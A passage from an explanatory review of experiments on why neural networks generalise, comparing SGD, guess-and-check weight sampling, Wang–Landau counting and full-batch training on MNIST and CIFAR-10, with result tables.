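Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are all you need*, avoided the infinite-width approximation by guessing weights at random. They drew the weights of LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 parameters, uniformly between −1 and 1 until the network fitted 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. Larger training sets were impractical because matching even 32 random labels by chance would take about four billion guesses.

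The networks found by guessing generalised about as well as those trained with SGD when the two had a similar training loss after their weights were rescaled to a standard size. Chiang and colleagues note that SGD did much better when the losses were not matched, because most guessed networks had a higher loss. Comparing networks at equal loss therefore removes part of SGD's contribution.

For larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues used methods that change weights by trial and error and keep the improvements, such as pattern search, which changes one weight at a time. These methods also reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's, which is evidence that gradients aren't essential. The results aren't evidence that volume decides the outcome, because a local search doesn't sample all solutions fairly, as the researchers acknowledge.

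#### The effect of the starting weights

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of the apparent agreement between SGD and guess and check to the starting weights. They trained 2,000 LeNets on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When the weights started between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With the much smaller weights of a standard initialisation, SGD averaged 96.3%. Guess and check did not improve, because rescaling a layer of this network doesn't change the predicted classes.

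Large starting weights produce large scores, so the loss and its gradient become tiny as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly. SGD then barely changes the weights, and the margin stays small. With smaller starting weights, SGD keeps changing them and widens the margin, as the theory of homogeneous networks predicts. Peleg and Hein used no weight decay, so the improvement came from gradient training alone.

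Peleg and Hein then varied the architecture. Wider networks generalised better with SGD but not with guess and check, so the benefit of width came from the optimiser. Deeper networks generalised worse with both methods, which suggests that the architecture was the cause. Peleg and Hein used very small training sets in all these comparisons, and don't claim that depth is harmful in general.

#### More data narrows the gap

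Yang and others reached the opposite conclusion with larger training sets. In many of their models, the most common test accuracy among low-loss networks was at least as good as SGD's. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement, and tested training sets of intermediate size.

They used networks with roughly 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, and all ten classes of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. To count networks too rare to find by guessing, they ran the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics, which took more than three weeks in some runs. The algorithm flips a few weights at a time and steers away from accuracy levels it has already visited often. The number of networks at each level is calculated from how strongly the algorithm has to steer away from that level to visit all levels equally.

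For the basic network on MNIST, the test accuracies in per cent were:

| Training images | Random sampling | Full-batch training | Small batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |

Across all architectures and both datasets, full-batch training beat random sampling by 21 to 30 percentage points with 30 images and by 5 to 14 points with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias is essential when data are scarce, and that the architecture becomes more important as data accumulate. This fits Fan and colleagues' finding that good minima take up relatively more space as the dataset grows.

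The gap may have narrowed partly because accuracy rose overall. In the table, randomly sampled networks made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch networks with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. The ratio of their errors to those of small-batch networks fell from 1.6 to 1.4. It is therefore uncertain whether the gap would close with tens of thousands of examples.

Every weight in the experiment is +1 or −1, so all networks of the same size have the same norm and the same L2 penalty. A smaller final norm therefore can't explain why some generalise better. Full-batch training matched or beat small batches in 16 of the 18 comparisons, so the advantage over random sampling came from following gradients, with no sign that batch noise was needed.

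### Replacing batch noise with a penalty

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, tested the role of batch noise at a more realistic scale. They trained ResNet18 on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, first with SGD and then with the whole training set at each step. Both versions used random crops and flips of the images. Each row from the fourth onwards keeps the changes above it:

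| Training method | Steps | Validation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70 |
| Full batch, 300 epochs | 300 | 75.42 |
| Full batch, 3,000 epochs and a gentler schedule | 3,000 | 87.36 |
| With a limit on the gradient's length | 3,000 | 93.85 |
| With a gradient penalty and twice the learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54 |
| With the penalty computed on blocks of 32 images | 3,000 | 95.68 |

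The gradient penalty is the term that Smith and colleagues derived for SGD, and it increases with the size of the gradients on separate batches. Geiping and colleagues computed it on fixed blocks of images, so it introduced no randomness. Adding it to SGD raised accuracy only to 95.81%, as one would expect if SGD already produced most of the penalty's effect.

Longer, more stable training closed about 18 points of the original 20-point gap, and the penalty with its higher learning rate closed the last two, so most of the gap had little to do with regularisation. Simple random noise was a poor substitute for batches. Adding it to the full-batch gradient in the 300-step runs gave 61.41% or 79.25%, depending on the type of noise.

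To remove the remaining randomness, Geiping and colleagues also trained without random crops and flips. Full-batch training reached 89.17% accuracy, while SGD reached 84.32% with its usual settings and 90.07% with tuned settings. On a fixed dataset with ten altered copies of each image, full-batch training reached 95.11% and SGD reached 95.20%.

These results isolate the effect of batch noise, but they can't separate the optimiser's effect from the architecture's because every run followed gradients. SGD and full-batch training both used weight decay, yet full-batch training stayed about two points behind without the gradient penalty, so the results also don't show that an L2 penalty can replace SGD's noise.
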